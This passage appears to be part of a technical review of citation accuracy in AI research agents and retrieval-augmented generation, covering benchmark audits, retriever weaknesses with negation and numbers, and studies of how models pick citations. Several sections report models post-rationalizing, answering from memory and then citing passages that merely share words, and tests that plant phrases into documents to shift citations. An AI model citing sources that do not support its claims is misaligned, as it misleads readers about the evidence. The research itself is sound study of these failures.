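In August 2025, *DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, tested whether public products cite worse in deep research mode than in ordinary search mode, as they should if more searching always damages citations. It used 303 questions. Of these, 168 were about debates and were often worded to favor one side ("Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"), and the other 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

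The method uses two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source the system lists. The first grid marks which sources each statement cites. GPT-5 reads the full text of the pages and marks in the second grid which sources support each statement. Citation accuracy is the share of cells marked in the first grid that are also marked in the second. A statement counts as unsupported if none of the listed sources supports it, including sources the statement doesn't cite.

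| Product and mode | Statements per answer | Citation accuracy | Unsupported statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| You.com, search | 13.9 | 68.3% | 30.8% |
| You.com, deep research | 52.7 | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Perplexity, search | 18.8 | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 30.1 | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Microsoft, Bing Chat | 10.5 | 65.8% | 23.1% |
| Microsoft, Copilot Think Deeper | 36.7 | 62.1% | 90.2% |
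| OpenAI, GPT-5 with web search | 34.9 | 31.4% | 58.9% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 deep research | 141.6 | 79.1% | 12.5% |

Citation accuracy was higher in the deep research mode for three of the four companies, and only slightly lower for Microsoft. GPT-5 improved by 48 points while writing four times as many statements. These results show that long reports can have accurate citations. They don't refute Onweller and colleagues, because companies build their research modes differently from their search modes and may have trained them to cite more carefully.

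You.com's second research mode, ARI, fits the overload explanation better. It listed an average of 199 sources per report, compared with 57 for the mode in the table, and its citation accuracy was 39.3%.

The last column is less reliable than it looks. It shows what share of the statements relevant to the user's question were unsupported, and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report the share of relevant statements separately. For GPT-5 in both modes and for You.com's ARI, these two percentages add up to exactly 100. The definitions give no reason for this, which suggests a mistake in the calculation. Perplexity's figures are also hard to reconcile. The cited source supported the statement in 58% of its research citations, yet no source supported 97.5% of its relevant statements. Both can be true only if nearly all the supporting citations were attached to irrelevant statements.

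The judge is only moderately accurate. Its correlation with human labels was 0.62 on 100 checks. If the judge and the humans each accepted half of the pairs, they agreed on about 81. That error rate could change the order of products with similar scores, but it could hardly explain GPT-5's 48-point gain.

The paper reports a citation accuracy for Google's research agent of 50.3% in its results table but 40.3% in its text, and does not explain the difference. Both figures are far below the 81% that Du and colleagues measured for Google's agent a few months earlier with *DeepResearch Bench*. That study used different questions and a different scoring method, which merges repeated claims. Results for research agents are therefore not comparable across studies, even for the same product.

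### Biomedical questions without a known answer

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) asks agents about medical research questions that scientists have not yet settled. Jeong argues that these questions are good for testing citations because a model cannot pass by repeating an expected source from an answer key. Three models with downloadable weights could search PubMed (a database of medical papers) and nine other biomedical collections before they answered.

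Of the 4,863 citations they produced, only 0.7% had an identifier that did not exist. GLM-5.1 then read the title and abstract of each real source and judged whether it supported, partially supported, or did not support the claim. Jeong calls a citation to a real source that does not support the claim a "wrong paper". Claude Opus 4.7 served as a second judge.

| Model that wrote the answer | Real citations | Supports | Partially supports | Wrong paper | Wrong paper, second judge |
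| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% | 10.6% |

The partial column matters more for on-topic failures than the 15.9% Jeong emphasizes, because a source that supports part of a claim is nearly always on the right subject, while a wrong paper may not be. In one case, a model gave the efficacy of a COVID-19 vaccine as about 91% and cited an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right and the answer named the correct trial, so the only mistake was the identifier.

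Adding the two columns gives 62.6% of real citations without full support. The paper's text gives the partial share as 28.1%, which would make the total 44%, but the table is more likely to be correct because its three shares add up to 100%. Some of the partial verdicts may also be too harsh, because a paper can contain a fact that its abstract leaves out. Judging from abstracts alone seems to affect the wrong-paper verdicts less, since a judge that read the full text of 149 sources classed 16.1% as wrong papers.

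The two judges agreed fairly well on whether a citation was to the wrong paper, with a Cohen's κ of 0.755 on 118 citations (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Agreement was weaker in a small check by people without medical training, with κ of 0.29 and 0.51, and they flagged fewer citations than the models did. Jeong treats 15.9% as an estimate that depends on the judge, and 10.6% is just as defensible until medical experts have checked a sample.

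Mistakes in extracting claims can easily make an audit count failures that aren't real, as happened in this one. The extraction software had left about 11% of the snippets as reference fragments with no claim in them, and the judge marked these as unsupported. Jeong found the fault, extracted the claims again and had both judges repeat their work. All audits of long reports need an extraction step like this, but few describe how often it goes wrong.

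Some of these citations may not have come from retrieval. DeepSeek-V4 answered 31% of a set of 1,969 questions without using any tool, so any papers it cited in those answers must have come from its training. A model that retained the details of a trial but not its identifier could easily produce the vaccine error.

The highest failure rate in the paper is for the model-written "gold" answers that were meant to serve as a reference for each question. Jeong audited about 360 of the citations in these answers and found that nearly all the identifiers existed, but about 74% of the sources did not support the claim. Jeong therefore never uses those citations as correct answers when scoring agents. Other benchmarks and training sets built from model-written answers could contain the same kind of errors.

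### References in cardiology reviews

According to Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026), a summary of a medRxiv preprint, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three newer commercial models with web search write 270 cardiology review articles and checked all 8,050 references against PubMed. The share of problematic references was 11.5% for GPT-5.5, 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

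Fabricated references made up only 0.6% of the errors. In 77%, the reference had a valid PubMed identifier that belonged to a different article. Yesil Science describes these as real papers cited for claims they do not contain, but the wrong article does not always match the topic. Another cardiology paper would look plausible but probably lack the evidence, while a reader would notice from the title that a paper on eye surgery was a mistake. If the reference also gives the authors and title of the correct article, a patient reader can still find it.

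A reference can also pass this kind of check without supporting its sentence. The rates for the three models therefore do not measure support, and the share of unsupported cardiology claims could be higher or lower.

Errors were about as common on heavily researched topics as on obscure ones. The difference between topics just missed statistical significance (P = 0.052), so the study doesn't rule out a real difference. Jeong found a similarly modest spread in *OpenBioRQ*, where the share of wrong papers ranged from 8% to 18% across 12 medical fields.

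Shin and colleagues also tested an automated checker based on chain-of-verification, a method in which a language model works through a series of checks before giving a verdict. The checker flagged 60 of the 62 problematic references (96.8%) in a set of 270 that experts had already assessed. It accepted 98.6% of the rest, which implies three false alarms. It caught every fabricated reference and every identifier that led to a different article.

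This is far better than the judges in Verma's legal study, which missed 39–63% of wrong page numbers in court opinions. But the tasks are very different. A checker can find a mismatched identifier by comparing the title in the reference with the title in the database, whereas Verma's judges had to notice that the cited page, though from the right case, did not contain the relevant passage. The result suggests that software can easily remove most identifier errors. It provides little evidence about sources that are correctly identified but only partly support the claim, which were the largest group in Jeong's audit.

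### Legal research tools

A 2024 study by Magesh and colleagues found that commercial legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17–33% of test questions. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or "misgrounded", meaning that it cited a source that does not support its claim. The share of misgrounded answers alone is therefore lower.

The companies have had two years to change these products, so the figures describe earlier versions. They are still evidence that a closed, professionally edited database does not solve the problem. Every case in such a database is real, and most cases that a search returns are on the right area of law, but the tools still cited some of them for claims the cases did not support. Verma's study is newer, but it tested general models on planted errors, so it cannot show whether legal research tools make fewer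 errors than before.

### Human authors

People also cite papers that do not support their claims. *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, an article from CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota research center, quotes researchers who write that systematic reviews have found errors in about one in four references in medical journal articles. GPT-5.5's 11.5% in the cardiology study appears better than that, and the other two models appear only slightly worse.

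The comparison is very rough, mainly because "errors" can mean different things. A reference may misspell an author's name or give the wrong volume number, but the reader can usually still find the paper, and the paper may fully support the claim. Researchers who study citation accuracy call it a quotation error when the cited paper does not support the statement. The one-in-four figure counts both kinds of error together, but only the human rate of quotation errors would be comparable with the support rates for AI agents.

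The units differ too. The journal figure is a share of references, while Onweller and colleagues count each pair of sentence and link, so a source that an agent cites badly in five sentences counts as five failures. The journal articles were also edited and peer reviewed, while the AI reports were first drafts. That should favor the journal articles, although the researchers quoted by CIDRAP take the journals' error rate as a sign that peer reviewers do not routinely check references.

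Even if human and agent error rates could be compared perfectly, equal rates would not mean equal harm. An author who misquotes a paper has usually taken several months to publish one article, and a reader may know the author's reputation. An agent can produce a report with a hundred citations in minutes, for a reader who asked because they did not know the subject.

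## Why retrieval returns passages on the right topic without the needed evidence

Many of these failures begin during retrieval, before the model writes anything. A retrieval system ranks passages by how well they match a question, and a passage can match closely without containing the fact needed to support what the model later writes.

### How a system picks its passages

The system splits its documents into passages, scores each passage against the query, and often rescores the highest-scoring ones with a slower model called a reranker.

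BM25, a long-established scoring method, raises a passage's score for every query word that appears in it. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long passages lose points.

Suppose a user asks whether telvarine, the invented blood pressure drug, causes dizziness in older adults. The table gives each passage a simplified score, which is the share of the question's five main words (telvarine, cause, dizziness, older, adults) that appear in it, counting "causes" as "cause".

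| Rank | Passage | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Dizziness in older adults has many causes, so doctors should ask patients on telvarine about it. | 5/5 |
| 2 | Telvarine did not cause dizziness in adults aged 40 to 65. | 4/5 |
| 3 | Of the patients over 70, 4% felt light-headed on telvarine and 4% on a placebo. | 1/5 |
| 4 | Store the tablets in a dry place. | 0/5 |

The model then writes, "In older adults, dizziness was no more common with telvarine than with a placebo." Only the third passage supports this, but it uses "over 70" and "light-headed" instead of the question's "older adults" and "dizziness". If the system gives the model only the top two passages, the model may still write the sentence, either from its training or by overstating what the second passage says, but it will have no good source to cite.

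### What a dense retriever learns

A dense retriever compares embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) instead of words, so it might rank the third passage higher. If *q* and *p* are the embeddings of the query and a passage, scaled to length 1, the score is:

sim(*q*, *p*) = *q*₁*p*₁ + *q*₂*p*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*p*ₙ

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The retriever in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) represents each text with 1,024 numbers. Systems normally compute passage embeddings in advance, so they must use the same list of numbers for every question later asked about a passage.

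Developers train these retrievers by contrast. Each training example has a question *q*, a passage *p*⁺ that counts as a match and a passage *p*⁻ that does not. Vargas, Valem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Topical Similarity*, use a common version called the triplet loss:

loss = max(0, sim(*q*, *p*⁻) − sim(*q*, *p*⁺) + *m*)

Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. With a margin *m* of 0.2, a matching passage that scores 0.70 and a non-matching one that scores 0.60 give a loss of 0.10. Once the gap between the scores reaches 0.2, the loss is zero and the example no longer changes the model.

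The choice of which passages count as matches determines what the loss rewards. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) describes two common sources of matches. MS MARCO is a large collection of search queries with labels for relevant passages. Contriever, a retriever trained without labels, treats segments of the same document as matches and text from other documents as non-matches, which comes close to rewarding a shared topic directly. A newer method, *xPRT* (2026), also learns from related passages within one document.

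If the non-matching passages in a retriever's training data are mostly about other subjects, the model can reach a low loss just by recognizing the topic. Many developers therefore add "hard negatives", which are non-matching passages that resemble the right one. According to *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026), the earliest dense retrievers differ mainly in how they obtain their negatives. But even with hard negatives, the loss compares passages with a question and does not measure whether a passage entails a sentence in the eventual answer.

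### The search runs before the claims exist

In standard RAG, the system searches with the user's question before it writes the answer, so it does not select passages to support particular claims. An answer about telvarine and dizziness might also mention the usual dose or a safer alternative, and those claims need evidence that the system did not search for. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) describes the difficulty as having to anticipate, before the reasoning starts, what evidence it will need.

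Agents can search again as they learn more, which helps, but they usually still gather their sources before they write the report.

Searching after the claim is written removes the timing problem, but the search can still miss the needed evidence. *Peerify* (2026) takes claims from peer reviews and searches the reviewed manuscript for the section that settles each one. Its best setup, a dense retriever combined with a reranker, left the right section out of the top ten passages in nearly half of the cases.

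### Details that barely change the score

Adding a single "not" can reverse what a passage supports while leaving nearly all its words unchanged. *NevIR* (2023) tests retrievers on pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, with one question for each document. A system passes only if it ranks the right document first for both questions, so random guessing scores 25%. In *Reproducing NevIR* (2025), van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues repeated the test with newer models.

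| Method | Pairs ranked correctly |
| --- | --- |
| TF-IDF (word matching) | 2.0% |
| DPR (an early dense retriever) | 6.5% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B (the best dense retriever) | 39.0% |
| Jina reranker v2 | 65.2% |
| OpenAI o3-mini as a reranker | 77.3% |

Scores can fall far below 25% because a system that ignores the negation ranks the same document first for both questions and therefore always gets one of them wrong.

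Training on NevIR examples raised the scores of dense retrievers to about 50%, but one model became much worse at ordinary searches. Stopping its training at a better point prevented part of that decline. The gains carried over to a second negation test for only one type of model, a reranker, so most of the models had probably learned the style of the examples more than negation itself.

For *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited real documents so that each supported the opposite of one original claim, producing 63,372 pairs of original and edited documents. Two recent dense retrievers, Qwen3 and Jina, scored the original above the edited version in 56% and 52% of pairs, with a typical score difference of only 0.01. BM25 did so in 69%. The queries were general topics that both versions could match, so a small difference isn't necessarily a mistake.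 BM25's higher rate is probably due to the edits changing some words that the query contained, rather than to BM25 handling negation, since word matching does very badly on NevIR.

Dense retrieval may also be less at fault than some results suggest. *Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a dense system failed almost completely at finding medical abstracts that contradict a claim, but that system also used 25 query templates and a complicated scoring formula. When the researchers applied the same simple negation filter to the results of each method, dense retrieval scored 0.766 and BM25 scored 0.750 (1 means that a contradicting abstract always came first).

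Embedding models also handle numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 of them on 1,000 questions, each with two possible answers that differed only in a number. For example, one question asked who owns over 15% of a company, and the answers gave an investor's stake as 20% or 5%. On average, the models scored the right answer higher 54% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. They did best on numbers like 0.8 (62%) and no better than chance on four-digit numbers.

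Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 embedding models on measurements. In two popular models, "2.5 meters" was closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". Similarity generally tracked a number's spelling more than its size. A retriever using such a model could hardly distinguish a trial report with a fall of 9 mmHg from one with a fall of 19 mmHg.

There is less evidence on dates and populations. Deng and colleagues left out questions about time because such comparisons are more complex, and Opitz and Michail tested durations but not calendar dates. Neither study tested changes to the population, but changing "adults over 70" to "adults aged 40 to 65" would probably move the score about as little as changing a number does, because it alters as few words.

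### Short passages and repeated names

Fayyaz and colleagues measured how much the answer contributes to a dense retriever's score, compared with superficial features of the text. They built their documents from Wikipedia sentences, with 250 questions per test. In the simplest test, two documents differed only in their first sentence, which named the subject of the question in both but contained the answer in only one. Most retrievers trained on labelled data gave the document with the answer a higher score on average, while the original Contriever gave it a lower one.

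Other features often had a larger effect. Scores rose when the document was short, when it repeated the subject's name or spelled it exactly as the question did, and when the evidence came near the start.

The researchers then combined several of these features. For a question about who publishes the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document repeated the game's name and mentioned its mixed reviews but did not name the publisher. The other document named the publisher in a sentence surrounded by text about a town in Nigeria. The eight retrievers tested ranked the document with the answer above the other in only 0.4–8.0% of cases.

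That is a worst case, because real pages seldom surround a fact with eight sentences on an unrelated subject. But retrieval still favors, to a lesser degree, a short overview that keeps repeating the subject's name over a long report that gives the needed figure in its twelfth paragraph.

### Passages without their context, and pages nobody opened

Splitting a document into passages can separate a finding from the sentence that limits it. If one passage ends with "telvarine did not cause dizziness" and the next begins "These results apply only to patients under 65", the first passage will match the question about older adults better than the second, so the model may receive the finding without the limit.

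Dates are easy to lose this way too, because a sentence about "this year" depends on a date that may appear only at the top of the page. *AbstRAG* (2026) argues that a single similarity score cannot show which missing link, such as a date or a broader term, connects a passage to a question. The model then either fills in a connection that the passage does not support or misses the evidence.

Agents that search the web face another version of the problem, because they see a short preview of each page in the search results and have to decide which pages to open. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave two agents a wrong hint with each question. The Qwen3.5 agent adopted the hint in ten answers. In eight of these, its search had returned the page with the correct answer, but it opened that page only three times. The other agent, Nemotron, adopted 21 wrong hints and found the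 right page for none of them. These numbers are tiny, but they show that failing to find the page and failing to read it are separate problems that need different remedies.

### Facts spread over several documents

Some claims need two passages that have little in common. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of asking when the director of *Parasite* was born. One passage names the director, Bong Joon-ho, and another gives his year of birth without mentioning the film. A third, about an award the film won, is on the right subject but contains neither fact.

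*Bridge Evidence* (2026) uses the term "bridge evidence" for documents, like the one that names the director, that score low against the current query but supply what the agent needs for its next search. The usual relevance measures undervalue these documents because they rate a text only by its value for the current query.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) estimates how much retrieval failures lower accuracy on questions that need several facts. When models received ten retrieved passages, their accuracy was 22–44 percentage points lower than when they received long documents certain to contain the evidence. With 200 passages the gap shrank to 0–10 points. The documents came from different pools, so part of the gap may reflect a harder search. Still, the improvement with 200 passages suggests that much of the evidence was in the collection but ranked too low.

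No single retrieval method reliably finds all the needed passages. Chen and colleagues looked at cases where only one of two methods, BM25 or a dense retriever, had all of them in its top five results. The dense retriever was the successful one in 34% of these cases on one dataset and 80% on another.

### Relevant context and sufficient context

Sometimes the evidence is not in the collection. A database lookup can come back empty, but as Chen and colleagues point out, a semantic search always returns its closest passages, even when none of them contains the answer. The model gets the same number of passages whether or not the collection has the evidence, with no indication when it is missing.

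*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes relevant context from sufficient context. Context is sufficient if the question has a plausible answer given the information in it. "Ali lives in Paris" is relevant to the question of which country Ali lives in, but it isn't sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

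Unlike entailment, the definition does not require an answer, so a system can apply it before the model writes one. But because it does not depend on the answer, it cannot guarantee good citations. The telvarine passages might be sufficient for the question about dizziness and still contain nothing about the dose that the answer mentions in passing.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to classify whether questions from three standard datasets came with enough context to answer them. The model had agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult test cases. In Musique, whose questions combine two to four facts, it classified the context as insufficient for 55.4% of questions. This share is surprisingly high because Musique supplies its own passages and the researchers used only questions labeled answerable in the dataset.

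Extra context also made the models decline to answer less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with retrieved documents. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100% to 18.6%.

The models also answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient, through prior knowledge, lucky guesses and sometimes because the context had been misclassified. When a system answers correctly from prior knowledge or a guess but can cite only what it retrieved, it will attach a relevant passage to a true sentence that the passage does not establish.

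These models are two years old, but newer work finds the same tendency in small models. Chen and colleagues told 12 models, none with more than 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0–99.3% of such questions. The researchers also built RINSE, a checker that reads the question and passages before the model does. When it compared a set of passages that had enough evidence with one that didn't, it scored the sufficient set higher 83.7% of the time. When RINSE was used to decide whether to answer, the models answered fewer of the questions that lacked enough evidence (51.1% on average, down from 63.6%), but also fewer of those that had it (78.3%, down from 86.1%).

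### What reranking can repair

A reranker reads the query and a passage together, so it can compare "over 70" with "older adults" directly instead of comparing a separate summary of each. Reranking a whole collection would be too slow, so systems rerank only the top passages from the first search.

Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Is Not Position*, measured the benefit of reranking on NevIR documents. Their first search combined dense retrieval, BM25 and another word-based method, and it ranked the two opposite passages correctly for both questions of a pair in 10.8% of cases. Reranking the top 20 passages raised this to 43.4% with a small reranker called BGE and to 59.0% with Qwen3-14B, a language model that graded each passage from 0 to 4. In 27% of the Qwen tests, the two passages got the same grade and the original search score broke the tie. 61% of the remaining errors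 occurred in these ties.

The collection had only 2,081 passages, and both documents of a pair nearly always reached the top 20. In a search of the whole web, the right passage may not reach the top 20, and a reranker cannot recover a passage it never receives. The reranker also has the same timing problem, since it normally scores passages against the question.

### Retrievers trained to find evidence

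Vargas and colleagues trained a retriever, CERA, on clinical trial reports in which experts had marked the evidence for a particular comparison, such as a drug's effect on an outcome. The non-matching passages came from the same report as the evidence, so the shared topic did little to distinguish them. In the test, CERA also ranked passages within a single report.

| Retriever | Top passage contains evidence |
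| --- | --- |
| Contriever without further training | 3.0% |
| Contriever trained with ordinary hard negatives | 16.6% |
| CERA | 25.9% |

CERA used the passages with the most subjective wording as negatives, assuming that evidence tends to be stated neutrally. The 3.0% probably understates Contriever's performance, because this experiment used the vector of one special token, whereas Contriever normally averages its vectors over all the words in a text. The other two rows are a fairer comparison. Even so, CERA's first choice lacked the evidence about three times in four. Some of the successes may contain only fragments of the evidence, since any overlap with the marked text counted.

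*Agentic-R* (2026) trains a retriever for search agents on both a passage's relevance to the current query and its contribution to a correct final answer. The second signal should help with bridge evidence, which relevance alone undervalues. But it can also reward a passage that helps the model recall the right answer from its training without supporting any sentence that later cites it.

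## How a language model chooses which passage to cite

Even when retrieval returns the right passage, the model has to pick it out from several on the same subject. In the earlier example, the claim is that dizziness in older adults was no more common with telvarine than with a placebo. Only the passage about patients over 70 supports this, but the passage that begins "Dizziness in older adults has many causes" shares more words with the claim.

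### The marker is a prediction

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*(*t*) = exp(*ℓ*(*t*)) / Σ exp(*ℓ*(*v*))

Here *ℓ*(*t*) is the logit of token *t*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The model then outputs the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. After the word "placebo", the main candidates might be a full stop and an opening bracket. If the model outputs the bracket, it then chooses a passage number in the same way. Training can make the right number more probable, but the calculation includes no check that the passage entails the sentence.

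Buchmann and Gurevych score each citation by the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose a model gives the opening bracket a probability of 0.9, the number 3 a probability of 0.2 and the closing bracket 0.99. The score is (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.99)^(1/3), or about 0.56. The brackets raise the score because they follow a fixed format, so the model looks fairly confident even though it gave a probability of only 0.2 to the number, which determines the passage.

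The probabilities still carry some information. When models listed several citations after an answer, the first was usually more likely to be right than the last. OpenAI's GPT models were an exception, with high precision throughout the list.

Some systems choose their sources before writing the answer. With the prompt that Cohere supplies for Command R+, the model first lists the retrieved documents it predicts are relevant, then those it predicts it should cite. It then writes the answer twice, once without citations and once with them. The model generates both lists and both answers by predicting text.

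### Answering first and citing afterwards

Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalization when a model answers from its training and then cites a passage that seems to agree, as in their Berlin example, perhaps just by matching words. They propose two conditions that a faithful citation should meet. If someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its answer or get it some other way. If someone adds irrelevant documents, the citation should stay where it is, as long as the answer does. Their planting test checks the second condition:

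1. Command R+ answers a question and cites its documents.
2. The researchers copy a cited phrase, usually two to four tokens long, onto the end of another document. A typical phrase is "Emperor penguin", which proves nothing by itself.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether it now cites the altered document for that phrase.

The phrase reappeared in 63–70% of the new answers. In those answers, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was a random document, 57% when it was a relevant document that the first answer had not cited, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else. So the model was far more likely to cite a document containing the phrase if the document was on the right subject.

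The paper's abstract reports that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, but the researchers measured that rate on inputs they had manipulated. A model might use a document properly in the first run and still switch to a second one when it contains the same words. The experiment also had no control, so it cannot show how often the model would have cited those documents without the planted phrase.

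### The same test with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added the control. They took about 500 questions from each of four datasets and gave the model five passages per question. The prompt required exactly one citation per sentence. Software then copied the four consecutive words with the most letters from a sentence into a retrieved passage that the sentence had not cited.

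In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage from an article about Ledger. After the software added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the Ledger passage was still in its input.

| Dataset | Passages from | Claims tested | Citations that moved | Share |
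| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 371 | 52 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 319 | 29 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 433 | 64 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 864 | 25 | 2.9% |

The control run uses the same input without the planted words. The effect of planting is the difference between the two rates:

effect = *P*(cites the passage | planted) − *P*(cites the passage | not planted)

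The second term is zero by design for the results in the table. Removing the four words restores the original input, and because the model always outputs its most probable token, it gives the original answer again, which did not cite that passage for that claim.

Another version of the test first replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question. The swap alone might have caused citations, so the researchers also ran the test without the planted words. The models then cited the substituted passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases. Planting the words had an effect of 10.8 points on Natural Questions, compared with 14.0 for a passage retrieved for the question itself. The retrieved passage drew more citations on all four datasets, but the gap was much smaller than the one for Command R+.

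The control matters most for passages that the first answer already cited for some other sentence. If a citation anywhere in the new answer counts, the control rate is 100%, because these passages were chosen for the test on the basis that the answer already cited them. The planted passage's rate of 79–90% therefore doesn't show that planting had an effect. Counting only citations on the matching sentence gives an effect of 11–20 points. Wallat and colleagues also looked for a citation on the planted phrase, so this flaw does not explain their 55%.

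It is unclear why Command R+ moved its citations so much more often. Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the phrase reappeared, whereas Khan and Bhuyan counted every claim. If the phrase reappeared in 60% of Khan and Bhuyan's answers, counting only those would raise their 14.0% to at most 23%. The rest of the gap must come from differences between the models, the planted phrases or the citation formats.

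Khan and Bhuyan describe their result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven, but like the 57%, this rate comes from tests designed to induce such citations. They acknowledge that the model may just be following instructions, because it was told to answer only from the passages and the altered passage does contain the claim's words after planting. Nobody checked by hand how often the planted words amounted to real evidence. In the Ledger case they did not, because "Heath Ledger plays the" is not a complete statement. Whether or not it was following instructions, the model cited a passage that was about the right character but did not support the answer.

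RAGTruth's low rate suggests that none of these numbers is a property of the model alone. RAGTruth's passages come from ordinary web pages and its answers are longer, but four datasets are too few to tell which difference matters. The software also always added the words at the end of a passage, and their position may have affected the result.

### Agents trained to give correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase a number called the reward. The agents received reward when their final answer matched the known answer. R-Search also received some for the steps of its search, but none of the three received any for citing the right passage.

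| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent was reliably better than the base model. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's 3-point increase on RAGTruth, and it was no longer significant when the researchers used a different version of the test or a looser way of counting.

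The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points. On Natural Questions, a fall of 7 points would halve the base rate, so training could have cut that rate by a quarter without the study detecting it. On RAGTruth, the base rate was too low to fall by 7 points.

The researchers also switched off the agents' own searching and gave every model the same five passages, which made the comparison fair but excluded any benefit from choosing better sources. Search-R1 answered "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The models therefore answered different sets of questions. The study also didn't include a version trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it can't isolate the effect of the reward.

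### Tracing the decision inside one model

These experiments show what changes a citation, but not how the model computes it. In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, that determine whether a citation follows an answer. The model processes text in a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms the information at each token, partly using facts learned in training.

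Researchers ran the model twice on each question. In one run, the input included a document that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." In the other, the document was a random sentence of the same form, such as one about another country's capital. The researchers instructed the model to cite the document only if it was relevant. After the word "Kampala", an opening bracket would start a citation and a full stop would end the sentence without one. They measured the model's tendency to cite as the bracket's logit minus the full stop's.

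Next they used activation patching, which copies the internal values at one location from one run into the other. If the preference changes, that location influences the decision. The score for a patch is:

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term is a difference in logits. Suppose the difference is 3 with the relevant document and −3 with the irrelevant one. If a patch into the run with the irrelevant document raises the difference to 0, the score is (0 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.5, so the patch restored half of the preference for citing.

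The decision seemed to begin with matching names. The first layer added information at "Uganda" in the document, and the model passed this on to "Uganda" in the question. The question had the same words in both runs, but patching the values at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. Those values apparently record whether the document mentioned the same country.

Many attention heads and feed-forward blocks in the middle layers then contribute to the preference for citing. Disrupting one particular head removed more than 60% of that preference, but restoring any single head typically brought back only 10–30%, so no single head seems to be responsible for it. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences. The researchers infer that the model may decide to cite in parallel with producing the answer, rather than as a result of it.

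They then strengthened or weakened the components they had found. Multiplying the outputs of components that favor citing by 1.2 produced more than 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly left out. Multiplying the necessary components by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents, though this is a very small sample. When the researchers applied one setting to the whole dataset, turning it up increased both correct and spurious citations and turning it down reduced both, so the setting affected how often the model cited more than how well it judged support.

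The effect partly carried over to HotpotQA, whose questions need several documents. Across 6,808 answers, the share that cited exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. Some answers failed only because of their format, such as writing "from Document 1" instead of a number in brackets.

The study is good evidence that these components influence whether this one model cites a single short document. It is weaker evidence about which of several related passages a model will choose. In the main experiment, the relevant document both named the country and gave the answer, while the irrelevant one did neither, so matching names and finding support always led to the same decision. A document such as "Uganda exports coffee", which names the country but not its capital, would distinguish the two. If the model cited it for the capital, that would be strong evidence that the model relies on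 matching names rather than finding support. Models many times larger, or models trained to cite long reports, may use a different mechanism.

### Stored knowledge is not always harmful

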